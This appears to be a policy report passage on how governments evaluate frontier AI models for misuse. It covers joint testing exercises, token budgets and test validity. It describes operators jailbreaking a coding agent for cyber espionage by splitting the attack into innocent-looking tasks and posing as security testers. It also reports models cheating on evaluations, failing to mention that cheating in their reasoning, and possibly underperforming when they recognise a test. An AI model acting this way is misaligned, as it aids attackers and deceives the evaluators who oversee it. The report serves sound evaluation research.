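By November 2025 there was evidence of such attacks in practice. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic described a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. The model searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at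 perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

The operators got the model to cooperate by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately and by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. The model made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its output. This account comes from Anthropic, which made the model and holds the records, and outsiders cannot easily verify the percentage of the work it attributes to the model. But even if the model did only half the work, it gave a different kind of help from the advice people worried about in 2023.

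The GTG-1002 campaign showed the limits of several existing tests. Question sets measure what a model knows about hacking, but the attackers needed a model that could use ordinary security tools over many steps. Refusal tests that present one openly harmful request at a time do not show what happens when an attacker splits a harmful task into dozens of innocent-looking requests. Agent tasks are closer to the real attack, but many require the model to finish alone. A model that gets stuck halfway fails such a test, even though in a real attack a human operator could correct it in a minute and let it continue.

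Evaluators can deal with the last problem by recording how far a model gets, not only whether it finishes. Singapore AISI recommends such partial measures for agents in general because a pass or fail is often insufficient. In misuse tests, evaluators could also let a person help the model a fixed number of times, which would be closer to how GTG-1002 worked.

In June 2026, Anthropic raised a different concern in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests. It wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, meaning those with money, equipment and trained people. But it judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. GTG-1002 was presumably well resourced too, so part of the change was that developers now had to take skilled attackers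 seriously in fields other than hacking.

Studies of beginners are a poor test of the threat from trained teams. A beginner may not know what to ask a strong model or recognise a good answer, so the study can miss the help an expert would get. A developer also cannot reassure the public by showing that beginners lack some essential skill, because a trained team already has it. Evaluators need expert participants, but specialists in the relevant areas of biology or chemistry are far harder to recruit in large numbers than students.

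The expected scale of attacks has also changed. In 2026 the European Commission warned that people could misuse advanced models to find software flaws, automate attacks and make incidents larger and faster, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. A test in which a model attacks one practice system can't show whether an attacker could run a hundred attacks at once. To find out, evaluators would have to measure how much each attack costs and how much human attention it needs. The Commission plans a European capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, but doesn't expect it to begin work until 2027.

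The earlier threats remain. A beginner with a chatbot is still a possible attacker, and probably gets better advice than in 2023. Evaluators have therefore had to add tests for new threats while keeping many of the old ones, which is difficult for a small institute. The record also suggests that a lack of foresight was only part of the problem, since American officials had written about automated cyberattacks two years before Anthropic's report, and NIST's January 2025 draft already treated criminals and nation states as separate cases.

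### The threats that different parties name

The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control (Vanschoren, 2025, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*). The first two mainly involve misuse. Harmful manipulation counts as misuse when someone uses a model to mislead voters or customers. Loss of control does not, because it can happen without an attacker. When enforcement was about to begin in the summer of 2026, the Commission also mentioned threats to fundamental rights, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

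The United States puts more weight on national security than the EU does, and its testing centre has no task comparable to the EU's protection of fundamental rights. But NIST's draft on misuse also covers sexual abuse imagery, which harms its victims without threatening the state.

Chinese organisations have also published lists, which differ from each other. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers seven areas. Three closely match the European list: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. The other four concern the behaviour of AI systems themselves, such as deception and self-replication. The laboratory analyses each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. This is similar to how NIST describes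 an attack.

World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a more recent list with a wider scope. It groups risks into five areas, from crime to effects on employment and education, and describes the first three as the most pressing because they have already caused considerable harm. The writing group was mostly Chinese, and a Cambridge researcher helped lead the project. The writers say they do not represent any country's position, so their list is weak evidence of Chinese government policy.

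| Source | Threats it names that involve misuse | Other risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, according to Vanschoren | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| NIST's misuse draft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sexual abuse imagery and fake intimate images | None, because the draft covers only misuse |
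| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyber offence; biological and chemical risks; persuasion and manipulation | Uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and crime; some risks to information and critical systems | Effects on society and thinking; catastrophic risks, including loss of control |

The first three lists all explicitly name cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which makes these the most promising subjects for shared tests. But these are only categories of harm. Two governments may both list "cyber offence" when one has in mind a teenager with ransomware and the other a foreign intelligence service. They would then need the different tests described above.

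### Why countries may reasonably choose differently

Governments prioritize different threats partly because their countries are exposed to different ones. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and tax offices online has more to lose from automated intrusions than one that still does much of this work on paper. A country with many biology laboratories has more trained people and equipment within reach of a potential attacker. Two governments could therefore agree completely on what a model can do and still spend their limited testing budgets on different threats.

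The EU AI Office and the American centre also have different legal tasks. The Office has a law to enforce, and can't ignore harms to individual citizens just because those harms don't endanger a state. The centre has ready access to national security expertise, so it makes sense for it to concentrate on threats that companies can't assess alone.

Classified intelligence is harder for partners to deal with. A government may know that a particular group has been trying to obtain a weapon, what the group has achieved and where it is stuck. That would justify a test aimed at exactly the step the group can't manage. But publishing the test might reveal what the government knows, and perhaps how it found out. NIST says that even developers may need to share some details only with national security authorities. Partners without access to the intelligence would see that a country had prioritized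 a threat that looked odd, but couldn't check whether it had a good reason. Secrecy would also protect a government with a bad reason, such as wanting to shield its own companies from an awkward test.

Governments may also see one another as the attacker. Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a group sponsored by China, and a Western institute could reasonably build a test around that case. A Chinese institute is unlikely to accept that description of the attacker, and would have its own concerns about foreign intelligence services. The World Internet Conference report avoids part of this difficulty by leaving out military uses of AI, but this also excludes some of the best-resourced attackers. Even the Network's members, none of them Chinese, do not share all their intelligence with each other.

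Governments could still describe threats in a common form without agreeing on who the attacker is. A test designer needs to know the attacker's skill, time, equipment and access to the model, but seldom the attacker's nationality. Two governments with different enemies in mind could therefore both use a test based on, say, a team of five experienced programmers working for a month. But each government would have to decide separately how likely such a team is to attack it.

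## Comparability and elicitation: why the same test gives different scores

Two governments that agree on an attacker and use the same test can still get different scores for the same model. A score depends partly on the evaluators' protocol and elicitation, including the token budget (how much text the model may read and write during a task). In three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network's members saw how much the protocol matters.

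### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions to show whether a model invents answers. The institutes knew that leading models already did very well on both, and wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than find out anything new about Llama.

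For GSM8K, each institute showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States' (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared their code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A program that accepts only a bare number may mark "42 apples" wrong, and a model that reaches its length limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer. Once the teams had aligned both settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the model's measured error rate there fell from about 10% to about 4%.

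For SQuAD 2.0, the teams deliberately prepared the model in different ways. Britain gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent more time on the prompt and gave detailed instructions suited to this particular test, and got 82.7. (The scores are out of 100 and give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.)

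Suppose SQuAD 2.0 measured a dangerous skill, and all three governments had agreed to require stronger safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more. The United States would have required them for Llama, but Britain and Singapore would not. Testing more questions would hardly have helped, because the British and American margins of error were already only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Those margins cover only chance variation within one protocol, and the gap came from using different protocols.

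The GSM8K gap was a technical problem that everybody wanted to fix once they found it. Nobody had made a mistake on SQuAD 2.0. Basic instructions are closer to what an ordinary user would type, and detailed ones give results closer to what a determined user could get. Institutes can find bugs by sharing code, but to close a gap like the one on SQuAD 2.0, they have to agree on what the test is for.

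The members discussed registering their methods before a test, and they tried reporting the range of scores from several ways of preparing the model. Llama's result on SQuAD 2.0 would then be about 73 to 83, and officials would have to decide which end to compare with the threshold. The upper end is more relevant to misuse, because attackers can keep whichever approach works best.

### Automated graders and human judgement

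Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The members produced 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades in the languages they knew.

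The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers could also interpret the marking guide differently, even within one language.

The Paris exercise also included cybersecurity tests of Mistral Large. This time the members agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which saved them time in the analysis. Britain ran the main tests, which consisted of 40 agent tasks in two languages and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, each run ten times. Because one institute ran the main tests, the exercise is weak evidence that several institutes would get the same score if each ran them separately.

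In July 2025, the members moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the model passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a hidden trap, such as a file containing instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

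In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two other AI models graded the transcripts, and so did people. On average, one model disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The participants concluded that automated graders cannot yet reliably replace people in judging what agents do.

In a set of 156 tasks, 23% is about 36 verdicts. The larger tested model passed about 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, a difference of about 15 tasks. Changing the grader could therefore affect more verdicts than changing the language, even though the effect of language was one of the things the members wanted to study.

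The automated graders were usually too lenient. In one task, the agent had to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the graders classified this as harmless. In another, a grader recorded an outright refusal despite noting that the agent had started on the harmful task. Leniency is the more worrying error in a misuse evaluation because it makes a model look safer than it is. People were also an imperfect standard, since they disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name.

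The Canadian team also noticed that the agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but failed to finish it because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. A low rate of completed harmful tasks can therefore mean that a model is incompetent, which gives no protection against a more capable successor.

### Settings and faults in the agent tests

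UK AISI led the other part of the July exercise, on cyberattacks. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers used two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, and two sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Intercode, with 79 tasks, and the much harder Cybench, with 40. They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

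Most changes made little difference to the success rates. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents found simple workarounds, but on Intercode total token use rose to 13 times the original amount for Model E and 120 times for Model F. With a much tighter token budget, some of those successes could have become failures. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E in their analysis but as F in their summary.

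A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the evaluator combines the results. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. An evaluator who averages over the attempts would report about 30%. An evaluator who counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds has about a 97% chance of counting it as solved (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The second method better reflects the threat from an attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught, because that attacker needs only one success.

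Some attempts may have failed because of faults in the test. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable", and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task required a file from the internet that the practice system could not reach, and both models failed it all ten times. The instructions for another task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

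A keyword search can miss faults, and an error message doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, especially since the agents could have solved these tasks in other ways. But the faults could have changed which model looked better. In one set of baseline runs on Intercode, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts and Model F in about 57%. If every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model E would have reached about 72% and Model F about 74%. That is the most extreme assumption, so the true effect was probably smaller.

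The United States had a smaller part in each exercise, though the July testers used the American centre's version of Cybench.

| Exercise | Led by | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Arithmetic, reading and multilingual questions | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber tests | Helped with the analysis |
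| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks | Not among the listed participants |

### A finding that soon needed correcting

In the July exercise, the testers doubled the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt and got almost no additional successes. They also used the logged token counts of successful attempts to work out the results for smaller budgets, and estimated that additional tokens had stopped making much difference before the budget reached 1 million.

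Model E often got stuck and restated the same plan, so it wasted most of the additional tokens. It used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but this is therefore weak evidence that it needed more. Model F tended to give up early. The testers have no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens, so the finding rests on three of the four combinations of model and test. They recommended setting the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and warned that stronger models or different tests might need more.

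Stronger models did need larger budgets. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from testing leading models on their private cyber tasks, as described in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The models had been released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the baseline of the July exercise, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI also used compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work so that a model can continue when it would otherwise run out of room. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones made better use of them.

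In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. It drew on UK AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens each. All ten models were still improving at the token limit, though by a generous definition that required a gain of only one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens.

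McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose above the level evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
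| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack. This makes large budgets especially important for cyber misuse. None of the seven benchmarks tests biological or chemical misuse, so these results are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help there.

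Progress in AI explains only part of the change since July 2025. One of the ten models that were still improving at 50 million tokens, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025, before the joint exercise. The participants used different tasks and tested two open models, which gave up or went in circles. With a stronger model and a much larger token budget, they might have seen the effect then.

The testers' advice has lasted better than their numbers. Evaluators can still follow the recommendation to set the token limit beyond the point of diminishing returns. But the testers also suggested finding that point with a comparable model. If newer models make better use of additional tokens, a limit based on an older model may stop a newer one too early.

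### Why a capped run gives a lower bound

When evaluators stop a run at a fixed budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues record whether each attempt succeeds and how many tokens it has used by then. On a pass-or-fail test, the score at a budget of *t* tokens is:

S(t) = (number of attempts that succeed within t tokens) ÷ (number of all attempts)

A larger token budget *t* can only add successes, so the success rate S(t) never falls as *t* rises. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Four succeed, after 1 million, 4 million, 12 million and 45 million tokens, and one never does. An evaluator who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens reports a success rate of 20%. The rate would be 40% with a limit of 5 million and 80% with a limit of 50 million.

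A token cap is most likely to hide success on the hardest tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens agents needed for 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Individual tasks vary considerably around this trend, but a cap will generally cut off the longest tasks first and so lower estimates of how long a task a model can handle.

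The effect can be large enough to change a decision. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The model would then exceed a 20% threshold only if the evaluators used the larger budget.

A capped score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, because leaked answers or faulty marking can make it too high at any budget. Scores also depend on the scoring method. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as successful if any of them was right. In half of their runs outside cybersecurity, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added about 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

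Such feedback is realistic for some attackers. A person trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, and can keep trying until one does. But someone who asks for advice on chemistry may have no safe way to check the answers, and could pick a wrong one even if the model also produced a right one. On HealthBench, models without feedback often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A score based on the best of many submissions would therefore overstate the help available to someone who can't check the answers.

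Evaluators also can't assume that a model has reached its limit when its score stops rising. The model may have been unable to keep track of its earlier work, or the testers may have limited the number of turns. Different tools or a better prompt could make the score rise again.

### Comparable results or the best possible result

Evaluators who want to compare models have good reason to test them all with the same prompt, tools and budget, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the test setup. But an attacker will use whatever prompts and tools suit a particular model, so evaluators who want to know what an attacker could get have an equally good reason to adapt the test to each model.

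These aims can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose evaluators use one standard prompt, and Model A scores 60 while Model B scores 50. They then spend a week improving the set-up for each model, and A scores 65 while B scores 75. If the threshold is 70, evaluators who ran only the standard test would clear both models, even though B is the more dangerous one and exceeds the threshold with a better set-up.

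The main advantage of a fixed protocol is that other institutes can repeat it. Evaluators can also use it to track progress over several generations of models, and it costs less because they prepare it only once. But a protocol that treats every model alike can still give higher scores to the models that its prompt happens to suit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even a well-controlled comparison may not bring out everything a model can do.

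With a tuned protocol, the score partly measures the evaluators' skill and patience. If a British team spends a month on a model and a Kenyan team spends two days, their results may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. There is no rule for when evaluators have tried hard enough, and a company that wants a low score has a reason to stop early. Tuning can also make a score too high, which is why the Network wants evaluators to hold some questions back from tuning.

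The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a rule that marking should stay the same while prompts may vary, which resolves part of the conflict. Consistent marking would have prevented the GSM8K problem, where part of the difference in scores came from how software read the answers. But the rule doesn't cover how the three institutes should have prepared Llama for SQuAD 2.0.

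Misuse evaluations often need both kinds of result. A government may want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, which requires a comparison under equal conditions. It also needs to know whether the new model is dangerous at all, which requires the best result the evaluators can get. The simplest solution is to run a common baseline first and then a tuned test, and report them separately. The July exercise already had a common baseline, since all the teams started from shared settings before varying them.

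When the two results conflict, the tuned one should normally decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A genuine success under tuned conditions shows that the model has the ability, and an attacker who puts in more effort may be able to use it even if the model fails under standard conditions.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

UK AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve of success rate at every token budget up to the largest tested. This removes some of the conflict, because institutes no longer have to agree on a single budget. If one institute tests up to 5 million tokens and another up to 50 million, they can compare their results up to 5 million. Readers can also see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

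A curve is also useful for threat models. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the lower end shows what people with few resources could do, while the upper end is relevant to well-resourced attackers. A model that solves a task for a few dollars is a concern even if the only threat considered is amateurs, but one that needs a thousand times as much computing is mainly a concern if a criminal organisation or a state might pay for it.

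But a curve over budget deals with only one of the choices that affect a score. It wouldn't have closed the gap on SQuAD 2.0, where the institutes differed in their instructions and examples. Evaluators can also divide the same budget differently, such as into one attempt with 50 million tokens or ten with 5 million each, and McFadyen and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the test. Evaluators therefore still have to report the rest of the protocol.

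Tokens are also an imperfect measure of what an attacker has to pay. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives prices of $15 per million input tokens for one Anthropic model and $0.10 for one from Google, a 150-fold difference. Two models can thus have the same curve over tokens while one costs far more to use. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents for attacking and defending computer systems, instead uses runs with a limit on money, so the success rate can be calculated at any cost below that limit.

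However, curves plotted against cost go out of date faster. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark. Even at the slowest rate, an attack that costs $900 today would cost $100 a year later. Evaluators could report token counts to allow comparison with other tests, along with the cost and the date of the prices used.

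### What small institutes can afford

Testing with large token budgets is less expensive than one might expect. In the March 2026 study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid up to $20 per attempt for most of its tasks and nearly $100 for a few hard ones. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model or $35,500 for ten, which most government institutes could probably afford.

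The cost grows quickly when evaluators look for the upper limit of a model's ability. UK AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example, raising a model's success rate from 5% to 30% takes a 25-fold increase in budget, from 2 million to 50 million tokens. If the trend continued, another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The newest models already benefit from budgets above 100 million tokens. Evaluators must also repeat the work for every important model and each change to the protocol, and pay people to check the transcripts and repair the test environments. Cottier puts the cost of thorough evaluation at millions of dollars a year.

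*Optimal stopping* describes a tool UK AISI developed that could lower the cost of testing. The tool stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. Long cyber tasks are harder because a single rare success may be the most important result. The tool therefore requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so it saves the least in those cases.

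Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $1 on a small budget and 2% succeed. Each success then costs $50. On a medium budget, with attempts at $4 and a 25% success rate, a success costs $16. On a large budget, with attempts at $15 and a 30% success rate, it costs $50 again. Testing at the medium budget, where successes are cheapest, would save evaluators money but miss the additional successes at the large budget. Those matter because an attacker who expects to earn millions from a break-in won't mind paying $50 instead of $16.

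INESIA, the French institute, advises testing in more depth only if light tests show a signal. This is sensible for many purposes, but it can fail for agents. If a model needs 20 million tokens to break into a practice system, a light test with 2 million will show no signal, and the institute will stop testing when it should continue. The Network's guidance leaves open whether lighter versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

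INESIA's approach would work better if evaluators looked at the curve as well as the score. A model that solves nothing and has used most of its budget repeating itself probably doesn't need a larger test, but one that was still making progress when its tokens ran out should be retested with a larger budget, at least on the hardest tasks. UK AISI is trying to turn this into a rule by defining a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

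Until such predictions are reliable, small institutes could share the work with larger ones. A small institute could run the test at low budgets and check whether its results match a larger institute's at the same budgets. If they do, it has some reason to trust the larger institute's results at budgets it can't afford.

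## Validity: how long a test keeps measuring what it was built to measure

Two institutes can agree on a protocol, get the same score and still both be wrong about what a model can do, because a sound test can lose its validity. It can stop measuring what it was built to measure (construct validity), or its results can stop holding in real use (external validity). The best models may solve everything in the test, cheat, or recognise it as a test. Evaluators may also have to change the test to keep it from harming anyone, which makes new results hard to compare with old ones.

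### Saturation

UK AISI's main measure of progress in cyberattacks became saturated within about half a year, so it no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with 80% reliability. The tasks are self-contained hacking exercises, and a task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

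In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

The doubling time also determines how long the test will last. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, which is five and a half doublings from 16 minutes. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, the November rate implied that models would need more than three and a half years to reach that length, and the February rate implied a little over two. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and the sixth too once UK AISI lifted the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time, so the calculation is rough,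 but neither trend would have predicted these results from any reasonable starting point.

Six tasks are also too few to measure precisely how good these models are. If we treat the six as a random sample of long tasks, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks still has about a 5% chance of solving all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 61% to 100%, which includes UK AISI's 80% line. The institute says it cannot tell whether the two models represent a new, faster trend or a single jump.

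UK AISI keeps the measure usable by capping each task at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The cap preserves the comparison with older models, but the trend now shows only what models can do on a small token budget.

The institute also has harder tests, called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These scores can still rise, and UK AISI can still compare weaker models by counting the steps they complete. But both ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker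 has already entered, so a model could complete them every time and still fail against a company with a competent security team. UK AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should make the tests harder and improve their external validity.

A saturated test is still useful in some ways. If a government had decided that any model able to solve most eight-hour tasks needs stronger safeguards, a near-perfect score would be enough to show that a model needs them, even though the test can't distinguish between models above that threshold. The test also remains informative for weaker models. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. An institute that replaces a test for the newest models can therefore keep using the old one on open models for perhaps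 half a year.

### Cheating and the rule for scoring it

A model can also score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR defines the time horizon as the length of task that a model completes half the time, so its figures are not directly comparable with UK AISI's. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

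The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

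The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. UK AISI calculates from METR's earlier results that the horizon for software tasks doubles roughly every four months, so the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about a year and a half of progress. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is many times higher.

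Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a day-long task, solves it properly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 57% (4 out of 7) if they drop those attempts, and 70% if they count cheating as success. If the threshold is 50%, the model falls below it under the first rule and exceeds it under the other two.

Counting cheating as failure ensures that every recorded success is genuine, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly if there had been no shortcut. Leaving the attempts out may bias the sample, because a model may cheat more on tasks it finds difficult. In METR's case, this rule removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Counting cheating as success is usually the worst choice, because a shortcut in a test environment may not exist anywhere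 else. In a test of hacking, however, finding an unexpected way to the answer is close to the skill that evaluators want to measure.

Institutes can't settle the choice between these rules by collecting more data, so they have to agree on one if they want comparable results. They could fairly easily use METR's standard rule for the main result and report the results from the other two beside it. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

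Agreement on what counts as cheating would be harder. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a similar definition, which covers actions outside the scope of the task as well as forbidden ones. But its cyber tasks require models to break into systems, so each task needs a precise boundary around the systems the model may attack. If one institute allows an attack on a neighbouring machine and another forbids it, the same attempt would count as a success at the first and as cheating at the second.

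Every model that UK AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points either way, so these figures don't show that it cheats more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates are minimum estimates because UK AISI used another AI model to find the cases, and it may have missed some. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

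Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The institute has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts is slow, and UK AISI worries that pressure to keep up with faster releases will leave third-party evaluators too little time for it.

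### When a model recognises a test

Cheating usually makes a score too high, but a score can also be too low if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might then refuse a dangerous request it would otherwise answer, or deliberately do badly at a task it could complete.

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects high and low scores differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a genuine success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. This holds whether or not the model recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model cannot do, and awareness of the test weakens it further.

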